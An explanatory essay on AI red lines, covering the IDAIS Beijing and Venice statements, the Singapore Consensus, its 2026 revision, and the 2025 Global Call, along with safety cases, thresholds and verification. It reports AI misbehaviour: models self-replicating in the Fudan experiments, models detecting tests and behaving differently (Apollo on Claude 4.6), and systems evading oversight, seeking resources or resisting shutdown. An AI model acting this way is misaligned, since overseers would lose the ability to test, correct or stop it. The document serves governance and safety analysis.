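# AI Red Lines from the IDAIS Statements to the Singapore Consensus and the Global Call

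## The Beijing and Venice statements of 2024

In debates about artificial intelligence, a red line is a limit on what an AI system may do, or what people may use it for, that should hold under all circumstances. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, traces the idea to arms control, international humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing named five such limits. A partly different group met in Venice that September and proposed how governments might enforce them.

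Both texts came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which four computer scientists first convened in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao hold the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, hosted the Beijing and Venice meetings. It was then a project of the American nonprofit FAR.AI and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI labs. Meetings followed in Shanghai (July 2025) and London, and Tsinghua University announced the London meeting in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The organisers have a Cold War precedent in mind. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public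 Good*, likens the series to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West had met since 1957 to talk about nuclear weapons.

### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The participants called for "clear red lines" and wanted any system that crossed one to be shut down at once, along with every copy of it, but they did not list any lines. Their statement is reproduced in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group. They wanted governments to cooperate to maintain the capacity for such shutdowns. Developers would have to show regulators that a system would not cross the lines, before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training as well. The participants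 also asked for mandatory registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives, presumably partly because nobody can terminate every copy of a system without knowing where the copies are.

At Ditchley, then, a red line was a trigger, meaning that if a system did a certain thing, a drastic response would follow. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) used nearly the same definition in its interviews with 25 AI researchers in 2025. The Beijing signatories wrote prohibitions instead and left out the shutdown clause. Once a system crosses the line, a prohibition has failed and, unlike a trigger, doesn't specify what to do next.

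### The five lines

Twenty-four people signed the Beijing statement, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI. They included the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Zhang Peng and Li Hang of the Chinese AI developers Zhipu AI and ByteDance, respectively. The statement is not binding, so it placed no obligation on either company. On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

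The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing statement, concerns autonomous replication or improvement. Systems must not be able to replicate or upgrade themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The prohibition also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The qualifier permits any amount of self-improvement that people authorise and assist, which hardly mattered in 2024. By August 2026, however, Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which draws on Anthropic's own figures. "Leading" here means that the model does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output, an arrangement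 that the Beijing line, read literally, permits.

Bodkin and two colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, who signed the Beijing statement, argue that approving AI-written work "without comprehension is meaningless". They propose that independent auditors question the responsible staff, who may not use AI during the review, and stop development of anything the staff cannot explain. A year and a half earlier, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several employees of the Safe AI Forum, had conceded that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear". It similarly recommended that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems by the time AI agents automate most internal research. It put that point where doing without the agents would reduce a lab's productivity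 more than laying off half its engineers and researchers.

The words "and assistance" also cause trouble. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University gave two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the tools to operate a computer, told each system to replicate itself, and left it alone. The Meta-based system produced a separate running copy in five of ten trials and the Alibaba-based one in nine. On a strict reading, the paper's title is right, because the line requires both approval and assistance. The order to replicate could count as explicit human approval, but nobody assisted.

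The red line on power-seeking has a looser qualifier. A system should not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", but the signatories never define "unduly". An agent gains a little power if it asks for more computing time to finish a job, or if it accumulates money in accounts nobody watches. Most people would call only the second undue, but a tester could not tell from this sentence alone where to draw the boundary between them.

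On weapons, the signatories rule out systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", along with any breach of the treaties on biological and chemical arms. The word "substantially" permits some help, but the text gives no baseline for measuring it, such as the help available from a search engine or a textbook. "Actors" is unqualified, so read literally, the line covers even a nuclear power's own weapons laboratory, whether or not the signatories intended this.

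The red line on cyberattacks prohibits systems "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Because of the word "autonomously", it does not cover a system that helps a human attacker at every step. It also sets no dollar amount for "serious" losses.

The last red line, deception, applies to a system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four. It does not cover lying to users or fooling a tester once. The line is there because tests of the other four are worth little if the system can reliably fool the people running them.

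Three of these lines (replication, cyberattacks and deception) limit what a system is *able* to do. The power-seeking line limits what a system *does*, and the weapons line is closer to this second kind because it depends on how much help people actually get. This difference matters for testing. An evaluator can look for a capability before release by setting the task and trying hard to get the model to complete it. One success shows that the model has the capability, but repeated failures may only mean that the evaluator did not try hard enough. Conduct depends on circumstances, so a system that never seeks power in a laboratory may still do so elsewhere.

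The wording also determines which arguments a developer can use to show that its system has not crossed a line. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) distinguishes three: the system cannot take the harmful action, it cannot do so given the safeguards around it, or it could but reliably will not. On a literal reading, a model that could mount a serious cyberattack but always refuses has crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks, because it is able to mount one, while a model that knows how to make nerve gas but always refuses to help has not crossed the weapons line. "Able" may mean able with the safeguards in place, which would allow the second argument, but the text is unclear.

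*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the countries in its sample with prohibitions on general-purpose AI mostly ban certain uses of it, while the international debate on red lines is largely about capabilities.

### The Beijing roadmap

The second half of the Beijing statement is about enforcement. Governments would immediately require developers to register models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds", which the signatories did not quantify. Registration should let a government see the most advanced systems within its borders and stop dangerous ones from spreading or running. Regulators in each country would then adopt globally aligned requirements. These would be enforced through trade, with access to global markets depending on whether a country's rules met the common standard "as determined by an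 international audit". Because the audit would examine a country's regulation, not individual models, even a careful developer would lose access if its country were badly regulated. The signatories did not say who would conduct the audit.

Under the statement, developers bear the burden of demonstrating convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines. They could do so with rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A proof would be much stronger than an evaluation because it would show that a system cannot cross a line, not just that it didn't in a given set of trials.

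Finally, the signatories called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, a figure carried over from Ditchley. Some signatories asked for less individually. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the meeting, called that month for at least 10 or 15%, and AI Safety in China notes that Ya-Qin Zhang's proposal was also below a third.

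### What Venice added

The Venice meeting was meant to find ways to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), contains three proposals.

The first proposal concerns emergency preparedness. Hadfield explained the need for it in a New York Times report, reprinted by Portside, by asking "who are you going to call?" if someone detects models starting to improve themselves. Each state would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would meet in an international body, which would ensure that states adopt at least model registration, disclosure, and tripwires (conditions set in advance that trigger a response). Experts and authorities would add incident reporting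 and contingency plans. Later the body could set standards for checking that states apply the rules at home, again with loss of market access as the penalty.

The second proposal, the safety assurance framework, would require each developer to show the authorities in its own country that no system it builds or releases will cross red lines like the Beijing ones. Limited testing would be enough for models below an early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line, but developers would have to submit a safety case for models above it.

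Neither device was new. Four months earlier, Google DeepMind (2024) had announced "early warning evaluations" to alert it when a model approaches what it calls a critical capability level, and Google DeepMind (2025) kept them at the core of a later revision. The Venice signatories say they are building on such company policies. Their proposal differs in that states would require the tests and third parties would audit them.

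Safety cases come from industries like nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. It has objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments, evidence, and a scope outside which it no longer holds. The Venice definition is more demanding and requires "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe. Gardels, who set out to print the recommendations in full, has a milder version in which the developer shows "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner", so the wording evidently changed between versions.

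The third proposal is independent research into safety and verification, meaning ways to check that developers and states keep their promises. Global funds would pay for it and grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development (a third, in Gardels's version). The research would first let states check a developer's test results, and whether the protections named in its safety case are in place, without exposing trade secrets. Later, states might use audits, software logs or mechanisms built into AI chips to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs.

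Ya-Qin Zhang said at the time that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference in making policy, though he did not name any specific rule.

### One model through the framework

Suppose the authorities set an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks at the point where a model can break into a simulated company network with only occasional hints from a person. A developer's routine tests show that its new model can do this. The model has not crossed the red line, because it still needs hints, but the developer must now give the authorities a safety case.

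Goemans and colleagues have written a template for such a safety case. Its main claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer splits this into a claim about known kinds of attack and a claim about novel ones. For the known kinds, the developer draws up risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In one example, the system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a prepared system, and gives evidence that success at them indicates real-world skill. The developer then tests the AI system on these tasks, either automatically or in trials that record how much it helps people. The claim holds if the system cannot raise an attacker to the level of a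 more skilled one. Because the template covers help to human attackers and the Beijing red line covers attacks carried out without human control, the developer would have to add a risk model in which the system itself is the attacker.

Independent experts then review the case. According to Buhl and colleagues, the convention is to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces the reviewers. They would look for reasons the argument might fail, which the template calls defeaters. For instance, the practice networks may be easier to defend than real ones. Under the Venice framework, auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records. States "should" mandate the audits and regular testing. For a model past the threshold, they also have the option of requiring expert approval before any further training or deployment (the framework's wording is "could require").

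If the experts approve the safety case, monitoring continues once the model is in use, mainly because nobody can test for novel attacks in advance. The template therefore includes evidence that the developer will watch for such attacks and revise the case. The Venice signatories add automated checks of the model's behaviour, central databases of incidents, and run-time checks that shut the model down safely if someone operates it outside the scope of the case. A case also goes out of date as better tools and prompting make the model more capable. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of these expected gains and writes a new case when the model has used up that margin.

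If the tests had gone worse and the model had carried out a whole attack alone, no one could argue that it lacked the ability, and on the literal reading it would have crossed the line. The Venice text includes tripwires and contingency plans, but states have yet to agree on their content, and it has nothing as definite as Ditchley's order to terminate every copy.

### Are the lines too vague to test?

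The news site Futurism found the Venice statement "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might come about. Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues made more specific criticisms, though only 25 of the 182 invited took part, so their views can't be taken as representative of the field. The interviewers asked some of them about the Beijing red line on self-improvement. Opinion on red lines in general was split. One participant said that the "more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. A benchmark score is easy to test, but what people fear is "autonomous self-improvement", which nobody knows quite how to measure, given that even a compiler that optimises code might count. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or worried that a line drawn too early would block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless.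 Some preferred mandatory reporting to fixed limits.

The two-level scheme of Venice is a reasonable answer to part of this. It lets the red line stay abstract by placing a measurable threshold below it. The threshold can be crude because crossing it brings a developer more scrutiny, not a ban, so setting it too early does limited damage. At the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) renamed this threshold the "yellow line" in *Towards AI-45° Law*; Yang and Lu had both signed in Venice. The laboratory then applied the scheme in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reports that no model it tested crossed a red line, though several reasoning models entered the yellow zone for self-replication. Pan and colleagues had declared the self-replication red line crossed seven months earlier, and there was no agreed test to determine who was right.

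Some of a red line's vagueness also carries over to the threshold below it. Placing a threshold "close to" the line requires knowing roughly where the line is, and no score can determine what counts as "unduly." The Venice signatories wrote that scientific consensus on risks and red lines had yet to be built, and in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Ya-Qin Zhang still calls for research to define the lines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds can be challenging even for cyberattacks, which all the forum's member companies treat as a key risk.

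The demand for a *quantitative* safety case is even harder to meet. As an example of an objective, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. It is hard to derive such a probability from scores on hacking exercises. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative objective because they judged that nobody in 2024 could reliably evaluate quantitative risk thresholds for frontier AI. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described the field's threshold definitions as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". A developer could therefore submit a safety case today, but probably not one that meets the Venice definition. Buhl and colleagues also report an older criticism from other industries, that safety cases give false assurance. They add that practitioners mostly think safety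 cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence.

### "A global public good"

The title of the Venice statement calls AI safety a global public good, a phrase already in the Ditchley text. In economics, a public good is something that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish, such as a stable climate. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, argues that a company pays the full cost of making its system safe but shares the benefit with everyone, so markets will supply too little safety and states will be tempted to let others pay. That is an argument for public money, such as the Venice research funds.

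One objection is that calling safety everybody's concern can dilute the responsibility of the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems. The assurance framework largely avoids this problem because it puts the burden on the developer and names the domestic authority as judge. The objection does apply to the funds, which states, philanthropists, corporations and experts should all "enable" but nobody in particular has to pay for.

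A second difficulty is that safety research and capability research overlap. Better tools for seeing inside a model help its overseers but may also help someone build a stronger one, so a state that fears its rivals will not want to share them. The Venice signatories asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". Blomquist and colleagues consider incident response, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms separable from capabilities, but they do not consider much of alignment research separable. Under this classification, the emergency measures are the easiest part of the Venice proposals to share, and the foundational research is the hardest.

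Poorer countries have a further reason for suspicion. In climate negotiations, they feared that common rules would slow their growth to solve a problem other countries had caused, and Blomquist and colleagues expect them to have the same fear about AI. The fear has some basis, because the market-access clause in both 2024 statements would make access depend on a global standard that a country without an AI regulator could hardly meet.

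## What the Singapore Consensus took up in 2025 and 2026

Seven months after the Venice meeting, on 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical research into AI safety. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part, as did researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and officials from several governments. An eight-member planning committee wrote a draft, and participants commented on it in several rounds, in writing and in person. The final text, the Singapore Consensus, is dated 8 May. The organisers' web page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025), calls the text a "living document" and invites further comments.

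*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into three parts. Risk assessment means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is. Development means specifying how a system should behave, building it, and checking that it meets the specification. Control means monitoring the finished system and intervening when it misbehaves. The three are successive layers of defence, so one can catch what another misses.

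The planners excluded policy research, which largely determined what could carry over from IDAIS. A rule banning AI systems from doing something is policy, so the report could not include it even if every participant supported it, though it could include the research needed to define or enforce such a rule. Some IDAIS demands therefore have no counterpart in the Singapore report, including compulsory registration of models, the loss of market access, and the allocation of a third of research budgets to safety. Song and colleagues do call for "accelerated investment" in safety research, but they name no figure.

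### From red lines to thresholds

The term "red lines" appears once in the 2025 text, in the subsection on audits and benchmarks (1.1). Song and colleagues list five frontiers for future work there, the third of which is developing "technical 'red lines' or risk thresholds". The other four are high-quality evaluations, automated evaluations, protocols that different organisations can share, and ways to make audits count in decisions.

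Red lines and risk thresholds differ in what happens when a system reaches one, although the "or" presents them as more or less the same thing. A risk threshold is a measured level of risk that requires a specific action, "such as mitigation", so a developer whose model reaches it can add safeguards and carry on. The Beijing statement does not allow a system to cross a red line at all. The example in the 2025 report is looser in the same way: a system's ability to substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks "may be considered an unacceptable risk". This is broader than the Beijing line on cyberattacks, which covers only attacks a system carries out autonomously, but someone still has to decide whether the risk is unacceptable.

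Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who revised the Consensus that year, note that several developers' own tests could no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. Developers of leading closed models classified them as high-risk and added safeguards. Under the IDAIS texts, the developer has to demonstrate that a system will not cross a line, so an inconclusive test counts against the developer. Bengio and colleagues also mention companies that revised their safety frameworks once a system had crossed a threshold, but a limit that a company can move after crossing it is not a red line in the Beijing sense.

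Still, it is hard to tell when a system has crossed one of the Beijing lines, and thresholds address that weakness. Song and colleagues describe uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. This comparison supplies the baseline that the weapons line lacks, though someone still has to decide how large an increase is "substantial". Song and colleagues also call for better metrology, the science of measurement, because existing tests often fail to capture abstract concepts such as deception or power-seeking. More precise measurements would reduce the need for large safety margins. But according to both editions, current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, so a model that scores below a threshold may still be dangerous.

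### The five lines as things to measure

The Singapore Consensus treats most of the subjects of the Beijing red lines as capabilities that researchers should learn to assess. It lists cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge under dangerous capabilities (1.6). The subsection on loss of control (1.7) lists abilities that a system could use to escape human control, including evading oversight, carrying out cyberattacks, doing AI research, and "autonomously earning or seizing financial and computing resources".

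This treatment probably helps most with power-seeking. A tester can give a model a chance to acquire money or computing time and see what it does, which is easier than deciding whether it has "unduly" increased its influence. Song and colleagues also explain that a system that rigidly pursues the literal goal it was given may seek power as a side effect, without anyone intending it (2.1). They want researchers to study both what a system can do and its propensities, meaning how often and why it uses those abilities.

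Better measurement alone does not solve one problem with the red line on weapons. Some laboratory protocols serve both harmless and harmful experiments, and a user can split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent. A model could therefore help someone design a weapon without receiving a request that looks dangerous. For this reason, Song and colleagues treat how to draw boundaries around acceptable behaviour as an unsolved problem.

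Neither of the 2025 lists includes self-replication. Bengio and colleagues added it in 2026, citing the Fudan University experiments among other work. Xudong Pan, who led those experiments, is one of the 2026 contributors.

They also give much more space to a problem close to the Beijing line on deception. Models can now often detect tests and may behave differently as a result. When Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. This ability undermines the tests for the other four Beijing lines, although detecting a test does not by itself cross the line on deception.

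### Proof, audits and emergencies

The Venice signatories wanted a safety case with a quantitative analysis. The Singapore Consensus keeps the safety case but makes the quantitative analysis optional. Song and colleagues describe a safety case as a way for a developer to "convincingly demonstrate that their system is safe" (1.2.2), which requires assessing the system's whole life cycle and how its safeguards interact. They place mathematical proofs and numerical risk bounds in a separate research area and warn that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the most advanced systems. The 2026 edition softens "convincingly demonstrate" to "convincingly argue".

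The 2025 report is more specific about audits than the Venice statement, which asked for ways to check developers' claims without exposing trade secrets. Song and colleagues propose "double-blind" testing (1.3), in which evaluators cannot directly access the model's parameters and the developer cannot see which tests they run. The first condition protects the developer's property, and the second makes it harder for the developer to prepare the model for the tests. They consider secure methods of this kind possible. The remaining work is to build them and decide how much access each type of test needs. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still found a gap between what was possible and what auditors had.

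The Venice idea of using AI chips to check on other states also has a counterpart in the Consensus (3.1.2). Mechanisms built into the hardware could record who is running what, where and on how large a scale, and could block a job that fails an authentication check. Song and colleagues write that these mechanisms might help in "verifying compliance, even for international agreements and across borders". They see engineering as the main obstacle. The 2026 edition explains how this could work without giving away secrets. The chip produces a trustworthy statement about the computation, and the user decides whether to share it. A state could then, in principle, prove how much computing power a declared training run had used without handing over the model.

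The 2025 report also covers shutdown, which the Ditchley participants had wanted for any system that crossed a red line. Shutdown is difficult when a system is running in many places at once, or is doing something that cannot simply stop, such as driving a car, in which case another system has to take over. A capable system might also try to prevent its own shutdown. In 2026 this topic moved to a companion report on AI agents, where "interruptibility" is one of ten principles. Operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls.

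The Venice statement had proposed national authorities to handle emergencies and an international body to coordinate those authorities. The 2025 report proposes no such institutions and leaves open who would respond. It calls for research on how to report incidents and respond quickly without creating new vulnerabilities, for example by isolating a compromised component while essential functions keep running. That research would be useful to an emergency authority.

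### Why rivals would cooperate

The Venice signatories asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation distinct from their wider rivalry. Song and colleagues ask for less. They assume that companies and countries will keep competing, and they look for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would share out of self-interest. Their analogy is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange information on safety. Their examples include carefully defined risk thresholds, records of serious incidents, and warnings that a new system could be misused for crime on a global scale. But methods for bringing out *more* dangerous capabilities might be too sensitive to share, even though testers would find them useful.

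This argument is easier for a suspicious government to accept than the Venice one, because it does not require the government to put the common good first. But it is also narrower, since it does not cover safety techniques that make models more capable.

Bengio and colleagues extend the list to filters that keep weapons protocols out of training data, the risks of openly downloadable models, and hardware for verifying agreements. Their wording also moves closer to that of the IDAIS Venice statement. They want the leading AI powers and companies to share information and collaborate on research "for the global public good", and write that framing AI progress as an adversarial race serves no nation's population.

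### No citation, but indirect links

Despite this common ground, IDAIS does not appear in the text of the 2025 report or its 148 references, nor in the main 2026 report or its much longer reference list. Song and colleagues say they build mainly on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, and on 13 research agendas from bodies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British AI Security Institute. One of the 13 is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* whose authors include Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Dawn Song of Berkeley.

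The closest link between IDAIS and the Consensus is the phrase "areas of mutual interest". Song and colleagues credit the idea to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and others. Its co-authors include Conor McGurk, who co-founded the Safe AI Forum, the host of the Beijing and Venice meetings, and Saad Siddiqui, who works there. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a second reference for the same idea, the paper by Blomquist and others on whether AI safety is a global public good. People close to IDAIS thus helped supply an argument the Consensus uses, but this does not show that the red lines came from the Beijing statement. Safety cases, audits and thresholds were widely discussed by 2025, and the planners could have found all of them elsewhere.

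### The revision of 2026

The second Singapore conference took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, and the revised report followed in July. The largest change is a fourth part on societal resilience, which had been a single short subsection the year before. Bengio and colleagues say the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough. They call for faster repair of software vulnerabilities, screening of commercial DNA orders, and shared reporting of serious incidents. This approach is closer to the emergency planning in the IDAIS Venice statement than to the prohibitions in the Beijing statement, because it assumes that prevention will fail to stop some dangerous systems.

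Red lines also became more prominent. In the 2025 report, thresholds were "useful markers for further intervention". In the corresponding sentence of the 2026 report, they "serve as early warnings or red lines". This wording is similar to the two levels of the Venice framework, but the 2026 sentence does not separate the levels or say which thresholds belong to which, and it cites a different source, a paper on risk management by Siméon Campos and others.

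A new summary for policymakers goes further by making "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" a research priority for loss of control. It refers the reader to section 1.4, on assessing that risk, but that section defines no red lines and uses the term only in the title of a cited paper. The opening of the part on control repeats the reference and adds one to section 3.2, which contains no red lines either. A third passage calls for "operationalized red lines" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development beyond what society can manage. It refers to section 2, where the closest material is a discussion of how hard it is to draw boundaries for acceptable behaviour.

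In section 1.4, Bengio and colleagues list precursor capabilities that researchers have begun to measure, including autonomous replication, resistance to shutdown, and agents' ability to improve the software around them. They stress that each result holds for a particular model, set of tools, environment, task and budget. To turn one of these capabilities into a red line, somebody would have to fix all those conditions and then choose the success rate that counts as crossing it. Bengio and colleagues do not say in that section, for instance, whether the success rates in the Fudan experiments were too high.

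The same section describes ways of losing control that the Beijing lines probably don't cover. People might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, some of which can already earn cryptocurrency to pay their running costs. AI systems might also gradually gain economic, cultural and political influence through many separate decisions by people and institutions. The Beijing line on power-seeking prohibits a system from taking actions to increase its influence unduly, so it does not obviously apply when people keep handing influence to the system.

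### Who took part in both

Five of the eight planners in 2025 had signed the IDAIS statement from Beijing or Venice: Bengio, Russell, Song, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang. In all, about 14 of the roughly 110 contributors had signed at least one of the two statements, including Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum, Robert Trager of Oxford, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Chaochao Lu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

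The match for Hongjiang Zhang is less certain. The person on the Singapore list is described as chairman of the company WIZ.AI and adviser to the One North Foundation, while the IDAIS signatory was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. They are probably the same person, but the list does not confirm this, and excluding him would lower the count by one.

Hinton and Hadfield are absent from both the 2025 list and the 2026 edition. Yao is missing from the 2025 list but joined the 14-member steering committee in 2026. That committee included all four original IDAIS convenors and at least six people who had signed at Beijing or Venice.

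These names show that the two groups knew each other's work, but not that the Singapore contributors endorsed red lines. Someone who signs a statement of a page or two endorses its specific demands. The Singapore contributors attended a conference and could comment on a long draft, and Song and colleagues note that they took part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. An OpenAI or Google DeepMind researcher on the list has therefore not accepted any limit on what those companies build. Even on the research agenda, Bengio and colleagues report "a high level of agreement" on priorities but acknowledge that contributors disagree about how to rank them.

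## The Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025

The Singapore Consensus did not commit anyone to a limit, but by July 2025 several of the people behind it were asking for limits again. The fourth IDAIS meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July, produced a consensus statement about AI systems that deceive people or escape human control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists Hinton, Yao, Bengio, Xue Lan and Fu Ying among the signatories, along with newcomers to the series such as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun.

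They made three demands. Developers of advanced models should have to provide safety assurance through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design. The international community should establish what IDAIS calls "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

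Concordia AI finds much of this familiar from earlier IDAIS statements, which had mostly described the risks as future ones. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their developers' safety measures and controls. If so, red lines are more urgent, but compliance is also harder to verify. Concordia AI describes the proposed lines as behavioural, meaning they would limit what a system does, and a system that can mislead its testers may behave well only during the test. That may be one reason the signatories also wanted safety by design, which relies less on detecting misbehaviour.

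### The launch at the United Nations

On 22 September 2025, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level UN meeting marking the organisation's 80th anniversary. Three groups organised it with 20 partners: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris nonprofit that does policy advice and technical research; The Future Society, a nonprofit working on AI governance; and CHAI, Russell's research group at Berkeley. A campaign of that size was probably under way before the Shanghai meeting, so the short interval between the two doesn't show that the meeting led to the call.

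The press release *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) lists more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories at launch. Nine of the individuals were former heads of state or ministers, and ten were Nobel laureates. By July 2026, the Global Call's website counted more than 300 prominent figures, over 90 organisations, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and 15 recipients of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The last figure is not comparable with the earlier ten because it combines the two prizes.

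The Global Call for AI Red Lines' full list, *Individual Signatories*, is much longer. The organisers invite signatures from people "of significant standing or achievement" and review each submission, but the list includes schoolteachers, students and two Catholic priests.

### An agreement, or the start of talks?

The text is fewer than 200 words long and specifies no red lines. The signatories warn of engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation, mass unemployment, human rights violations and the loss of human control. They call for "clear and verifiable red lines", a phrase close to the Shanghai wording. These red lines should "build upon and enforce" existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and make all providers of advanced AI accountable to "shared thresholds". The Global Call for AI Red Lines had the same wording in February and July 2026.

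Enforcing the companies' commitments would not by itself produce red lines. The organisers define a red line on the website as a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". The pledge they cite from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul concerns risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". OpenAI's policy, which they also quote, is to halt development of a model with critical cyber capabilities only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Both commitments are risk thresholds in the Singapore sense rather than prohibitions.

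The deadline is ambiguous too. The signatories urge governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, "ensuring they are operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Read literally, this allows 15 months to negotiate the red lines and get the enforcement running. The organisers' timetable is far more modest:

- A group of willing countries promotes the idea in the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.
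- The UN's new scientific panel on AI publishes a brief on which lines are technically clear and verifiable.
- States endorse some initial lines at the February 2026 AI summit in India.
- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance summarises a worldwide consultation in Geneva in July.
- By the end of the year, either the General Assembly takes up a resolution inviting negotiations, or ministers from willing states launch talks on a treaty.

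On this schedule, treaty talks would begin around the signed text's deadline for enforceable rules. The timetable describes the India summit as upcoming, so it is probably not a later retreat from that deadline. A political agreement in 2026, followed by a treaty, would reconcile the timetable with the signed text, but a political agreement would lack robust enforcement.

### What the campaign cites

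Unlike the Singapore reports, the campaign cites IDAIS openly. In answering whether they are starting from scratch, the organisers name the Beijing statement as an example of scientific consensus. They also list official precedents, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU AI Act, as well as the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil society text. The organisers paraphrase Beijing as restricting systems that can replicate or evolve "without human oversight". This is weaker than the original wording, because oversight might mean only that somebody is watching, while the original requires explicit approval and assistance.

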